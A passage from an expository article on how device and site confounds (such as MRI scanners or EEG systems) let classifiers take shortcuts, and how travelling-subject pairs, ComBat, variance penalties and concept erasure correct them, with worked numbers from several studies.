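With 100 patients and 100 controls, SE(gap) is about 1.4 and the disease effect is 3 ± 1.7. Even with many thousands of patients and controls, the uncertainty would only fall to ± 1, because those people provide no information about the device's effect.

This error leaves part of the confound in the data. If the true device effect is 6, subtracting 5 leaves every patient's value 1 unit too high, and the device still matches the diagnosis perfectly. One unit is small compared with the variation between people, but a network can combine such errors across many features. With 1,000 independent features, each off by about 1 unit, a classifier with enough training data could use the errors alone to distinguish the devices with an AUC of about 0.99.

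### What the correction assumes

The calculation assumes that the device affects patients and volunteers in the same way, as does a confound regression fitted only on healthy people. If device B adds 5 units for volunteers but 7 for patients, the true disease effect is 1, and the volunteers' recordings would not reveal the mistake. This could happen if patients move more and device B is more sensitive to movement.

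The device effect must also be stable over time. If device B drifts by 2 units between the patients' recordings and the volunteers', the correction is wrong by 2 units, no matter how many volunteers take part.

The order of the recordings matters too. People may be more relaxed the second time, which could raise the measurement by some amount o. If everyone starts on device A, the average difference (B minus A) is the device effect plus o. If half start on device B instead, their average difference is the device effect minus o, and averaging the two halves cancels o.

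Even if all of this holds, the remaining 3 units might not come from the disease. The clinic's patients may be older than the university's controls, for example. Recordings of the same volunteers at both sites can reveal the measurement bias between the sites but not the sampling bias, so a model trained on the corrected data could still use age as a shortcut.

### Nine travellers and twelve sites

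Brain researchers call such volunteers *travelling subjects*. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) used them to correct a Japanese collection of functional MRI scans, which track changes in blood oxygen in the brain. For each scan, the team calculated the *functional connectivity* of 35,778 pairs of brain regions, which is the correlation between the two regions' signals.

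The collection covered 805 people at nine sites, of whom 482 were healthy and 323 had depression, autism, schizophrenia or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Diagnosis and site were confounded; for example, all 49 people with autism came from one site. About a third of the connections differed significantly between sites. Nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 travelled to twelve sites, including all nine in the collection, and were scanned in 411 sessions in total. The purpose was to find out how much of the difference between sites was due to the scanners.

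For each connection, Yamashita and colleagues fitted two equations at once. In simplified form, they are

patient or control: x = c + m(site) + s(site, group) + d(diagnosis) + e

traveller: x = c + m(site) + p(person) + e

where c is the overall average, m the measurement bias, s the sampling bias, d the effect of the disorder, p the traveller's own level and e the remaining variation. A site has the same m in both equations. The travellers were the same people everywhere, so they have no s, and their scans make it possible to estimate m separately. Whatever site difference remains among the patients and controls is then sampling bias.

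The effects of each factor averaged about zero over all connections, so their standard deviation shows how large they typically were.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Individual traveller | 0.0662 |
| Measurement bias | 0.0411 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.0377 |
| Depression | 0.0328 |
| Autism | 0.0297 |
| Sampling bias, healthy people | 0.0267 |
| Sampling bias, schizophrenia | 0.0217 |
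| Sampling bias, depression | 0.0214 |

The scanner typically changed a connection more than any of the three disorders did. Yamashita and colleagues describe scanner bias and sampling bias as both at least as large as the effects of the disorders, but in their figures only the largest sampling bias was that large. On average, sampling bias was smaller than the effect of each disorder. The autism figure also includes some sampling bias, because with only one site the model could not separate it from the effect of autism.

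A large scanner effect would do less harm if it changed different connections than the disorders do, but here the patterns overlapped somewhat. The correlation between a site's measurement bias and a disorder's effect averaged 0.13 in magnitude, with a maximum of 0.31 for depression and the scanner at Showa University.

The *phase-encoding direction*, a scanner setting that determines the direction in which the image is distorted, contributed the most to measurement bias, ahead of the manufacturer, the receiving coil and the scanner model. A standard correction for such distortions reduced the measurement bias by only 3%. Researchers planning a study can avoid part of this confound by using the same direction on every scanner, although some scanners do not allow it.

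Chance differences between small groups probably don't fully explain the sampling bias. A model in which each site recruits from its own subpopulation predicted the size of the bias better than one in which all sites recruit from the same population, but this comparison used only six sites and was barely significant (p = 0.047). If the subpopulation model is right, neither scanning more people at the same few sites nor sending more travelling participants between them would produce a representative sample.

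### How much of the scanner effect was left?

To test the correction, Yamashita and colleagues split the patients and controls into two halves, and did the same with the travellers' sessions. They estimated the measurement bias from one half, subtracted it from the other, and then estimated how much bias remained. The travellers' correction reduced the bias by 29%, while ComBat, which did not use the travellers, reduced it by 3%. The share of the difference between conditions that a correction leaves in new data is its *residual shift*, which was 71% for the travellers' correction and 97% for ComBat.

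ComBat probably performed so poorly because its estimate for each site mixes the scanner effect with the peculiarities of the people in the first half. Subtracting that estimate from the second half removes some of the scanner effect but introduces a new error.

The same nine men were in both halves of the test, so it was not fully independent and could not show whether the correction would work for people on whom the scanners have a different effect. The 71% probably understates how well the correction worked, because the estimate of the remaining bias also contains random error, and even a perfect correction would not have brought it to zero.

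The study also reports an improvement of about 40% in the signal-to-noise ratio, but this largely follows from the reduction in measurement bias. The ratio divides the size of the participant or disorder effects by the size of the bias, so reducing the bias to 71% of its original size would by itself raise the ratio by a factor of 1/0.71, or 1.41. The reported improvement is close to this, so the correction left the effects of individuals and disorders almost unchanged.

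Removing more scanner bias did not always improve predictions. When the team tested prediction models on data from outside the collection, ComBat gave the best results for recognising depression and estimating age, but it did worse than no correction for recognising schizophrenia. The travellers' correction did better than no correction in all three tasks.

### Three methods on twenty travellers

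In *Comparison of traveling-subject and ComBat harmonization methods for assessing structural brain characteristics*, Maikusa, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested the approach on the thickness and volume of brain regions. They scanned 20 healthy people with three procedures: one on a Philips scanner, one on a Siemens scanner with similar settings, and one on the same Siemens scanner with a different coil and different settings. They measured bias with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

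They compared ordinary ComBat with two methods that use the pairing. One estimates an effect for each person and each procedure, then subtracts the procedure effect, as in the worked case. The other is a version of ComBat that includes an effect for each traveller. The table shows how much each method reduced the average bias.

| Procedures compared | ComBat | Subtraction | ComBat with travellers |
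|---|---|---|---|
| Different scanners, similar settings | 59.0% | 85.0% | 81.3% |
| Same scanner, different settings and coil | 29.1% | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Different scanners and settings | 40.1% | 68.5% | 65.6% |

These reductions are much larger than 29%, but they come from the same scans that the team used to estimate the corrections. If all 20 people had completed all three procedures, subtraction would have made the three averages identical and reduced the bias by 100%, even if the correction didn't work for anyone else. The reduction was below 100% only because four scans were missing, so the three averages covered slightly different groups of people.

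A comparison with repeat scans suggests the same problem. Another 20 healthy people were scanned twice using the third procedure, so a change of procedure could not explain any difference between their two sets of scans. In two of the three comparisons, the bias left after subtraction was significantly smaller than this difference. The correction probably fitted some of the noise, because it made scans from two machines agree more closely than repeat scans from one machine. Maikusa and colleagues acknowledge that an independent set of travellers would have been a better test.

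In their uncorrected figures, the bias between procedures averaged 0.26 for cortical thickness, about half the difference that a large earlier study found between people with and without schizophrenia. A scanner difference of that size could easily hide a disorder or be mistaken for one.

### Why repeat scans on one machine help

The difference between one person's recordings on two machines always includes ordinary variation from one recording to the next. Warrington, Ntata and colleagues (2023), in *A resource for development and comparison of multimodal brain 3 T MRI*, therefore scanned people both on different scanners and repeatedly on the same one. Ten people each had one session on each of six scanners, which came from three manufacturers and were spread across five sites. Four of them also had five extra sessions on a single scanner, a different one for each person, for a total of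 80 sessions.

Repeats of this kind can also test part of the assumption that a device affects everyone alike. In the worked case, the differences between devices had a standard deviation of 4. If the differences between two recordings on the same device also had a standard deviation of 4, ordinary fluctuation would explain all of the spread. If that standard deviation were only 2, the device effect would vary between people, with a standard deviation of about √(16 − 4) = 3.5. Subtracting 5 from everyone would then be right on average but wrong for many individuals. The check covers only the kinds of people who took part, so testing healthy volunteers still can't show what the device does to patients.

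Warrington and colleagues also used their data to compare ways of processing the scans. The choice of processing steps significantly affected how well common measures, such as brain region volumes, agreed between scanners. Better processing offered benefits that statistical harmonisation did not.

### Adult travellers, child patients

The most demanding test applied a correction derived from adults to children. In *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*, Shou, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) scanned 14 adults on each of four scanners within three months, then applied the resulting correction to scans of 116 children with ADHD and 178 without it.

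Among the adults, 40 of 82 brain regions differed significantly between scanners before the correction and none did afterwards, but this again tests the correction on the same people it was estimated from. In the children, the correction reduced the average measurement bias only from 0.056 to 0.048 (14%), while ComBat reduced it to 0.031 (45%).

The reduction may have been small for several reasons. The scanners may affect children's images differently. The team also estimated the scanner effects with ridge regression, which shrinks estimates towards zero and so tends to correct too little. The measure of success is also uncertain, because most children had only one scan, which left the model little information for separating the effects of each site's scanner from those of its recruitment.

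ComBat also reduced the sampling bias by about a third in both groups of children, while the travellers' correction did not change it significantly. Shou and colleagues prefer the travellers' correction for this reason, since real differences between the children at different sites may be relevant to ADHD. The choice is less clear for a classifier, because if the sites recruited different kinds of children, a network can use those differences as a shortcut too.

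| Test | Travellers | Travellers' correction | ComBat | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita and colleagues | 9 | 29% | 3% | Other sessions of the same travellers, other patients |
| Maikusa and colleagues | 20 | 50–85% | 29–59% | The same scans |
| Shou and colleagues | 14 | 14% | 45% | Children |

The percentages are reductions in measurement bias, but each study measured the bias differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The largest reductions come from the test that reused its own data. All three studies used brain MRI, so their figures may not apply to cameras, microphones or other sensors.

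The ADHD study also shows why finding more differences after a correction is not evidence that the correction worked. After the travellers' correction, ten brain regions were significantly smaller in children with ADHD, compared with three in the uncorrected data and three after ComBat. But the children with ADHD were younger on average (10.3 years against 12.7), and 93% of them were boys, compared with 67% of the other children. When the team compared 94 children from each group, matched for age, sex and handedness, only one of the ten regions was still significantly smaller. That region, in the right temporal lobe, was also significant in the uncorrected data, so the finding did not depend on the correction.

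Recordings of travelling participants can correct only for the scanners those participants have visited. For example, *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* used such recordings to correct the data in which it looked for signs of depression, but used ComBat to correct the independent data in which it checked those signs.

### Using the pairs to train a network

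Researchers can also use the pairs during training and penalise a network if it gives different answers for two recordings of the same person.

*Conditional variance regularisation*, the method in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017), groups recordings that share a label and an identity. It adds a penalty for variation within each group to the usual loss. One form of the objective is

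L = average loss + λ × average of Var(f(x) | label, person)

where f(x) is the network's prediction for recording x and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a person with one recording on each device, the variance is ¼[f(x_A) − f(x_B)]².

Suppose a linear model has the score f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is a sign of illness and x₂ is a trace of the device, equal to 0 on device A and 1 on device B. A volunteer's x₁ is the same in both recordings, so the two scores differ by w₂ and their variance is w₂²/4. The penalty therefore discourages the model from using the device trace but not the sign of illness, even if device and diagnosis coincide for everyone else in the training data. Plain adversarial removal would penalise using both features.

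In the worked case, disease and device both raise the same measurement. A strong penalty would make the model ignore that measurement because it changes with the device, while subtraction would keep the 3 units that come from the disease. But the penalty also applies to traces of the device that subtraction leaves behind, such as differences in noise patterns or in combinations of features.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) treats this trade-off formally. A predictor is *counterfactually invariant* if changing only the confound would not have changed its answer for a person. The paper proves that the best invariant predictor in the training data is also the best invariant predictor in new data if the new data have a compatible causal structure and the same proportion of each label. But a predictor that is not invariant may have a lower worst-case loss. Invariance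 is best when the parts of the input affected by both the label and the confound contain no useful information, although in the worked case those parts do contain useful information.

#### What pairs reveal that group comparisons miss

Many of the training methods described earlier compare groups of people on different scanners. A network can pass such a comparison and still depend heavily on the scanner. Suppose there are two equally common types of healthy people, and a network classifies only the first type as ill on scanner A and only the second type as ill on scanner B. It wrongly classifies half of healthy people as ill on either scanner, so the comparison shows no difference between the groups. Yet every healthy person would get the opposite answer on the other scanner. Recording just one healthy person on both scanners would expose the problem.

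*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) gives a general proof that counterfactual invariance implies that predictions are independent of the confound in the appropriate groups, but that one cannot tell from such independence how close a predictor is to being invariant.

The same paper also gives a reason not to demand perfect invariance. If every part of the input depends on the confound, the only invariant predictors are almost always constant, so they give everyone the same answer. This is a realistic concern when a device leaves traces throughout the image, as in the photoacoustic study. A moderate penalty allows some dependence on the device so that the prediction can still be useful.

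#### Pairs protect only against the changes they contain

A network can't learn to ignore a change that never occurs within a pair. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* expresses this by measuring a shift Δ relative to the variation within groups. For a single property such as brightness, with variance σ² between recordings of the same person, the strength of the shift is

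Δ²/σ²

If brightness varies within people with a standard deviation of 2, a shift of 4 has a strength of 4. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same shift has a strength of 64, and if brightness never varies within a person, the strength is infinite. Pairs from two scanners therefore offer little protection against a third scanner that differs in some other way.

Real pairs also differ in ways unrelated to the device, because a person's posture, alertness or blood flow may change between recordings. *Noisy counterfactual matching* is designed for imperfect pairs like these. The variance penalty trains the network to ignore all such changes. This is useful for posture, but it could also make the network rely less on a real sign of disease that comes and goes, such as a tremor.

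### Recording each person in both label states

Researchers can also use repeated participants in the opposite way, by keeping the device the same and changing the label. They might record each person with and without a drug, or before and after treatment. If x is a measurement, p the person's own level, L the effect of the label state and T the effect of the session, then

x = p + L + T + e

The person's own level cancels out in the difference between their two recordings, which leaves the change in L plus the change in T plus noise. If everyone contributes equally to both classes, neither a person's identity nor traits such as age and sex can predict the label.

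The session effect remains even when the same participants are recorded under both conditions. In a treatment study, all the "before" recordings are earlier than the "after" recordings, so time and label are perfectly correlated (φ = 1). A network could tell the two sets apart by a software update or a worn sensor. If a measurement falls by 6 units after treatment, but the device drifted down by 4 units over the same months, the treatment effect is only 2 units. The patients' recordings alone cannot show this. Recordings of untreated people made at the same times would reveal the drift, if their condition had not changed.

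If researchers can choose the order of the states, they can balance it across people, which removes the average effect of time. But if each session contains only one state, a network can still identify the session and output its label, much as NeuroHeed identified trials from slow changes in the EEG. Alternating the states within each session makes this shortcut less useful, and testing on new sessions shows whether the network still relies on it.

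*A 1000-hour EEG–EMG–audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (Sato, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of three men made over many months with three EEG systems. One participant both read aloud and silently repeated his own earlier speech while wearing the same system. A network that distinguishes the two kinds of speech in his recordings cannot be using his identity or the type of device, though this design does not control every confound.

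A model could still use other differences between the tasks. Speaking aloud moves the face, and the electrical activity of facial muscles contaminates EEG. The participant also read aloud at his own pace, but did the silent repetitions in five-second windows that began with a key press. The team recorded the facial muscles separately, so other researchers can check how much of a result comes from muscle activity.

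The dataset is less suitable for separating the effects of people from those of devices. All three men used one of the EEG systems, but only one person used each of the other two. Sato and colleagues list the recording days, months and hours for each combination of participant, task and device, so users can see which factors vary together before they train a model. They also report that a decoder trained on these recordings was adapted to a session seven months later with 30 minutes of new data. A decoder may therefore need recalibration over time even when the person and task stay the same.

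When researchers can control both the state and the device, they can record each person in all four combinations. This gives an estimate of the device effect in each state and shows whether the device affects both states equally. They can't do this with most diagnoses, because they can't make a patient healthy for a second recording. But they can record some patients and some healthy volunteers on both devices to test whether the device affects both groups equally, as the subtraction assumes.

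## How much same-participant data does a correction need?

A correction estimated from a few volunteers leaves a small error in every feature, and a network can combine these errors to recognise the device. In *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out how many same-participant pairs a correction needs to keep these errors small, then tested the answer on pairs of EEG devices.

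### How much of the shift survives

Suppose each recording consists of d features. A team rescales and combines them so that, among recordings from one device, they are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Changing the device moves the average recording by a distance θ in some direction u, which may involve many features. The team records N same-participant pairs and takes the difference within each pair. The differences scatter around the true shift with a standard deviation of s in every direction, so their average, D̄, points only roughly along u.

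The correction deletes the direction of D̄ from every recording:

x_corr = x − (w·x)w, where w = D̄ / ‖D̄‖

It treats both devices alike, so it also works on a recording whose device nobody noted. If w matched u exactly, the shift would disappear. Otherwise the residual shift, which Aimoldin and colleagues measure as a share of the squared distance, is

1 − (w·u)²

How close w comes to u depends on the strength of the evidence,

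κ = Nθ²/s²

and the expected residual shift is exactly

(d − 1) × E[1/(d + 2J)]

where J is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean κ/2, and E is the average over J.

The simpler formula d/(d + κ) is too high by at most 1/(d + κ), and it is easier to interpret. In units of its own noise, D̄ has an expected squared length of d + κ, with 1 from noise for each of the d features and κ from the true shift. The fraction left after the correction is roughly the noise's share of that total, d/(d + κ).

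With d = 64 and a signal-to-noise ratio θ²/s² of 1 per pair, a typical feature shifts by an eighth of the spread in its paired differences. Correcting with 63 pairs then halves the shift, using 190 leaves a quarter of it, and using about 570 leaves a tenth.

Pairing still greatly reduces the number of people needed. Two separate groups of n people each give κ = nθ²/2. With the spreads in the earlier worked case (10 between people, 4 between paired differences), testing 16 volunteers on both devices provides as much evidence as testing a separate group of 200 people on each device.

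### Why a cleverer linear correction does not help

Aimoldin and colleagues prove that if the noise is normally distributed and equally strong in every direction, no linear map that deletes one direction does better in the worst case than the map that deletes D̄. Shrinking a direction isn't enough, because a classifier trained on the result could scale it back up. The direction has to be deleted, so the only choice left is which one. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, u is equally likely, given the data, to lie on any side of D̄, which makes D̄ the best guess. A team with prior knowledge of the direction, perhaps from the physics of the sensor, could do better.

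Deleting more directions hardly helps either. After D̄ is deleted, the data give no information about where the rest of the shift lies, so each further deletion removes only 1/(d − 1) of the shift left after the first. At d = 64 with half the shift remaining, that is less than one percentage point, and each deletion also discards ordinary variation that may include signs of disease. Using the correction only when the calibration data look unusually informative does not solve the problem. At d = 64 and κ = 32, restricting it to the most promising one in 100,000 calibration samples would lower the residual shift only from 66% to 55%.

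If the device of each recording is known, a team can subtract D̄ from one device's recordings, as in the worked case. On average, the squared shift that remains is d/κ times the original, so subtracting D̄ makes the shift larger when κ is below d. Multiplying D̄ by κ/(d + κ) before subtracting it lowers the remaining fraction to d/(d + κ), almost the same as for deletion. The shrinkage in Shou and colleagues' ridge regression therefore also had a benefit, because it protects against adding noise to the data.

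### The same limit for concept erasure

*Concept erasure* methods remove information about a chosen attribute from a network's representation. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average representation. The method of the same name equalises the averages with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, W rescales the features to be uncorrelated with equal variance, P picks out the direction in which the groups differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. This map changes the data less than any other linear map (with a constant added) that equalises the groups' averages.

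In practice the averages come from a sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that the guarantee then holds for that sample but not necessarily for new data. A common check is to train a linear classifier to predict the erased attribute. On the data used to fit the erasure, this check gives an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so the result is no evidence that the erasure will work on other data.

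Aimoldin and colleagues' formula gives the size of the failure. For a two-valued confound, LEACE and the related methods of mean projection and spectral attribute removal delete the same sample difference, so they leave the same residual shift. But they differ in how much else they change. In simulations with 64 features and 64 pairs, LEACE typically altered the data about twice as much as the other two, measured by squared distance.

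Some methods, such as iterative nullspace projection, do worse than the limit. This method trains a classifier to recognise the attribute, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. With 32 features and 32 pairs, one round left 69% of the shift, compared with 50% for mean projection. R-LACE matched the limit. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes R-LACE as a game between a linear predictor that detects the attribute and a projection that hides it.

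Without pairs, erasure has the same drawback as plain adversarial removal when the confound correlates with the label. He et al. prove that equalising the averages must then either destroy the linear signal for the label or leave the confound readable among people with the same label. Their variant of LEACE instead equalises the averages within each label group. On chest X-rays, where chest tubes were strongly associated with a collapsed lung, it recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost.

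### Why detection needs fewer pairs than repair

A statistical test can detect a device effect with too little data to remove it. The test sums the squares of all d values in the average difference, again in units of noise. Without a shift, the sum is about d, give or take √(2d). A shift raises it by κ. The test therefore detects the shift once κ is a few times √(2d), but halving the shift takes a κ of about d.

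With 256 features, the sum is about 256 ± 23 without a shift, and a test at the 5% level flags a shift when the sum exceeds 294. At κ = 128, the expected sum is 384 and the test detects the shift with probability 0.999, but about two thirds of the shift remains after the best one-direction correction. For a shift of fixed total size, quadrupling the number of features roughly doubles the number of pairs needed for detection and quadruples the number needed for correction. The number needed for correction grows faster because every feature's contribution must be estimated accurately, whereas detection only requires showing that the total is too large, and noise largely averages out in a total.

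Studies do plan how many participants they need to detect site differences. *Lifespan Volume Trajectories From Non–harmonized T1–Weighted MRI Do Not Differ* scanned 23 young adults at three sites and calculated that 3 to 10 travellers would be enough to detect the differences in the volumes of individual brain structures. That many may also be enough to correct a single volume. A test with the usual 80% power requires an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, and subtracting an estimate that precise leaves about 13% of the squared difference. Correction needs more participants than detection when a test pools many features that each shift too little to be detected alone.

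### Sleepers wearing two EEG systems

Aimoldin and colleagues tested the theory on recordings of 100 healthy people who slept wearing a clinical EEG system and a forehead headband at the same time. They used one night per person and excluded 15 people, nearly all because of a defective headband channel. For each 30-second stretch, or *epoch*, of sleep stage N2, they calculated the signal's power in 59 frequency bands on two channels, which gave 118 features.

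They randomly divided the other 85 people into 43 for calibration and 42 for testing, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows how much of the squared average shift remained in the test group after a correction based on a given number of calibration participants.

| People | 1 epoch each | 8 epochs each | 128 epochs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 69% |
| 4 | 90% | 65% | 50% |
| 8 | 84% | 51% | 31% |
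| 32 | 57% | 22% | 13% |

One epoch from each of 32 people was more useful than 128 epochs from one person. With eight people and eight epochs each, a test detected the shift in 97% of draws, but the correction left half of the shift in place.

A classifier can use even a fairly small residual shift. If the features were normally distributed, a linear classifier could tell the devices apart with an AUC of about 0.87 under the original shift (θ² of about 2.6). The AUC would still be 0.79 if half the squared shift were removed, and 0.66 if all but 13% were removed.

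Subtracting the average difference did worse than deleting the direction of that difference at every calibration size. With eight epochs per person, subtraction did worse than no correction when the calibration data came from fewer than 12 people. Subtracting a difference estimated from a single epoch from one person made the squared shift 48 times its original size.

Across 80 combinations of people and epochs, the predictions had a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. They were too pessimistic for one person with 128 epochs (76% predicted) and slightly too optimistic for 32 people with 128 epochs (10% predicted). The test partly favored the predictions, because the team estimated the size and variability of the shift from all 43 calibration participants, even when the correction used only one.

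A second test used 2,291 paired recordings, with 225 features, from 16 people who wore Neuroscan and Flex EEG systems simultaneously. Each random split divided the people into two groups of eight. A correction based on 16 pairs from each of eight people left 50.4% of the shift, compared with a predicted 50.8%. Across 30 combinations, the prediction was typically off by half a percentage point. Subtraction made the shift larger in every combination.

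### More people or more recordings?

The rows of the table level off because the device shift differs from person to person. Perhaps the headband sits differently on each head. All of one person's epochs share that person's own shift, so more of them give a more precise estimate of the individual shift, but not of the average one. If P people each contribute n pairs, then

κ = Pθ²d / (B + W/n)

where B is the variance of the shift between people and W is the variance between epochs from the same person, each summed over all features. More epochs reduce only W/n, so κ can never exceed Pθ²d/B.

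In the sleep data, B was about 9 and W about 100. One person could therefore provide a κ of at most about 35, while halving the shift takes about 118. Yamashita and colleagues suggested that either more travellers or more sessions per site might improve their estimates of scanner effects. By this formula, extra sessions with the same nine men would eventually stop helping, so the two are not interchangeable.

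Recruiting people costs more than recording them for longer. If recruiting one person costs as much as recording c epochs, the best number of epochs per person is

n = √(cW/B)

At c = 100 this is about 33 epochs, or 17 minutes. By the same formula, a budget worth 1,330 epochs could pay for any of these designs:

| People | Epochs each | Predicted residual shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 565 | 64% |
| 10 | 33 | 32% |
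| 13 | 1 | 76% |

The epochs should also come from different parts of the night, because neighbouring epochs resemble each other. With eight people and eight epochs each, the correction left 56% of the shift when the epochs were consecutive and 51% when they were chosen at random.

To plan this way, a team needs estimates of θ², B and W, which a small pilot can supply. Pilots of eight nights gave a median recommendation of 31 epochs per person. Their estimates of how many people would halve the shift were less reliable. The median estimate was nine, close to the ten or so actually needed, but individual estimates ranged from 6 to 23.

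Brain-scanning projects have found it hard to recruit many travellers. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* describes 20 people who each visited six scanners. The first ten took more than two years, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Traveling Subject-Informed Harmonization Increases Reliability of Brain Diffusion Tensor and Neurite Mapping* drew on a larger project, in which 75 people each visited only five or six of 13 sites. Spreading the visits over more people makes sense if scanner effects vary between people as much as the headband's did.

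### Are 19 to 26 travellers enough for a scanner upgrade?

The same question arises when a hospital upgrades its scanning procedure during a long study. In *Effects of upgrading acquisition-techniques and harmonization methods*, Itahashi, Aoki and colleagues (2021) scanned 64 healthy adults on the same machine with an old and a new procedure, which also used different head coils. Linear classifiers could tell the two procedures apart with more than 92% accuracy from the thickness, area or volume of 400 brain regions, or from functional connectivity.

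The team estimated the effect of the upgrade from random subsets of the volunteers, removed it from everyone's scans, and retrained the classifiers. The LASSO classifier's accuracy fell to 50% when the estimate came from 19 to 26 people. Ordinary ComBat needed about 58 people for connectivity. Itahashi and colleagues conclude that 19 to 26 travellers might be necessary before an upgrade.

That number is probably too optimistic an estimate of how many participants are enough. As in Maikusa and colleagues' study, the test included the people whose scans produced the correction. The LASSO also drops features that look unhelpful. If it drops them all, it gives everyone the same answer and is right half the time, even if a weaker shift remains that a classifier with more training data could find.

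The other two classifiers' accuracy fell below 50% for some measurements when more than half of the volunteers contributed to the estimate. Itahashi and colleagues suspect information leakage. The likely cause is the reversal between training and test folds that Snoek and colleagues found after correcting a whole dataset at once. An accuracy of 50% could therefore occur where this reversal cancels out the remaining shift.

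The result for subtraction gives a rough check. Subtraction leaves a share d/κ = 1/(Ne²) of the squared shift, where e is the typical shift of a feature divided by the standard deviation of its paired differences. The study reports average values of e of 0.85 for thickness and 0.24 for connectivity. With 26 travellers, subtraction would leave about 5% of the squared shift for thickness but two thirds of it for connectivity. Reducing the connectivity share to 5% would take around 350 travellers. The number of travellers needed therefore depends heavily on the measurement.

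The accuracy of ComBat without same-participant pairs depends on sample size in a similar way. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) adjusted artificially modified brain scans to match a reference site. The test error was high with fewer than 8 people, reasonable with 16 to 32, and close to its minimum with 64 or more. *Bias Introduced by Multiple Head Coils in MRI Research* compared two head coils in 77 people and tested its correction factors on independent data, which is a stronger test than reusing the same volunteers. The factors substantially reduced the differences between the coils.

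### Differences that a shift in the average does not capture

All these corrections adjust averages. Within one person's night, a difference in averages accounted for a median of about 76% of the measured difference between the two sleep EEG systems. For all 85 people together, it accounted for only 31%. The rest lay in how the features varied and correlated, which no linear correction of this kind can remove. *Image harmonization*, a review of correction methods, notes that the standard linear model for travelling participants also leaves out differences in spread.

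Much of this remaining difference may come from the same variation between people that limits the value of extra recordings. In the sleep data, the part of the device shift that varied from person to person was about 3.5 times as large, in squared terms, as the part everyone shared. Even a perfect estimate of the average shift would therefore leave most of the device's effect on any one person uncorrected.

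The proof that no linear map can do better is also less conclusive for real data, where noise is stronger in some directions than in others. For eight people with eight epochs each, Aimoldin and colleagues can prove only that the best possible residual shift lies between 30% and 52%. A better method may exist, but when they tried the obvious one, giving less weight to noisy directions, it improved the result by only half a percentage point in that case and by at most 6.5 points in any other.

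The work is a preprint from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. Both of its tests on real data used EEG from healthy people wearing two recording systems at once. MRI scans on two scanners have to be done in separate sessions, and differences between the sessions add noise to each pair of scans. Correcting a scanner shift of the same size would therefore require more people scanned on both machines.

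## Do large pretrained models still learn confounds?

Paired recordings are expensive to collect, so it would help if newer models needed less correction. Many teams now start from a *foundation model* instead of training a network from scratch. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, usually without labels, so that others can reuse it. A team can freeze this network, leaving its weights unchanged, and train only a small classifier on the features it computes.

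Varied training data should make any one confound less useful. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* makes this argument for pathology foundation models, which learn from tens of thousands of tissue slides from many laboratories and scanners, but adds that the evidence is mixed. Better features should also help, because a confound adds little when the signs of disease are clear, as in the earlier calculation for two devices.

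However, pretraining can't change the correlations in the data a hospital later uses to train its own classifier. If 80% of its ill patients were scanned on scanner A, the scanner is as useful for predicting the diagnosis as it would be without pretraining. Training without labels doesn't necessarily discourage a network from encoding the scanner either. One common method hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in, and information about the scanner's typical colour and noise probably makes that easier.

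### Telling image collections apart

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested whether a network can tell which collection an image came from when the collections are varied. They took a million training images from each of three large collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from a general crawl of the web). The trained network named the correct collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%.

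The result doesn't depend on one choice of data or network. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections from a set of six, and accuracy was always above 62%. A network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4% on the original three. As a control, they drew three fake collections at random from YFCC, and accuracy on new images stayed at chance.

File compression or colour processing could have revealed which collection an image came from, so Liu and He also trained and tested networks on degraded images. Accuracy was 78.1% after heavy blurring and 68.4% after they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, so the networks must have used more than fine technical traces. Some of the difference between the collections is probably in their content, since the human participants associated YFCC with people and scenery, and DataComp with products on white backgrounds. In the terms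 used for brain scanners, this is closer to sampling bias than to measurement bias, but Liu and He say the exact form of the bias remains largely unclear.

Features learned without labels can still be used to identify which collection an image came from. Researchers froze a network that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images from ImageNet, which was not one of the collections to be identified, and trained only a linear classifier on its features. The classifier named the correct collection for 76.2% of images.

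These results show that models can detect differences between the collections, but not whether those differences would help them predict labels, because the collections had no labels in common. Liu and He could compare only how well networks did at a pretraining task on each collection. Each network trained on a single collection did best on that collection, while a network trained on the same total number of images drawn from all six had the best average. This supports training on varied data, but it doesn't show how often a classifier built on such features would rely on a shortcut.

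### Encoded or used?

A network's features can reveal the hospital without the hospital affecting the diagnosis. Suppose that moving a slide from one hospital to another shifts its features z by a fixed amount Δ, and a linear classifier computes the score w·z. The score then changes by

w·Δ

If the classifier gives no weight to the direction of Δ, the score doesn't change, even if another classifier could use that direction to identify the hospital every time.

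A *nearest-neighbour classifier* cannot ignore the directions that differ between hospitals. It gives an image the most common label among the most similar training images, and every direction counts towards similarity. If images differ more between hospitals than between two types of tissue, the most similar image will come from the same hospital but show the wrong tissue.

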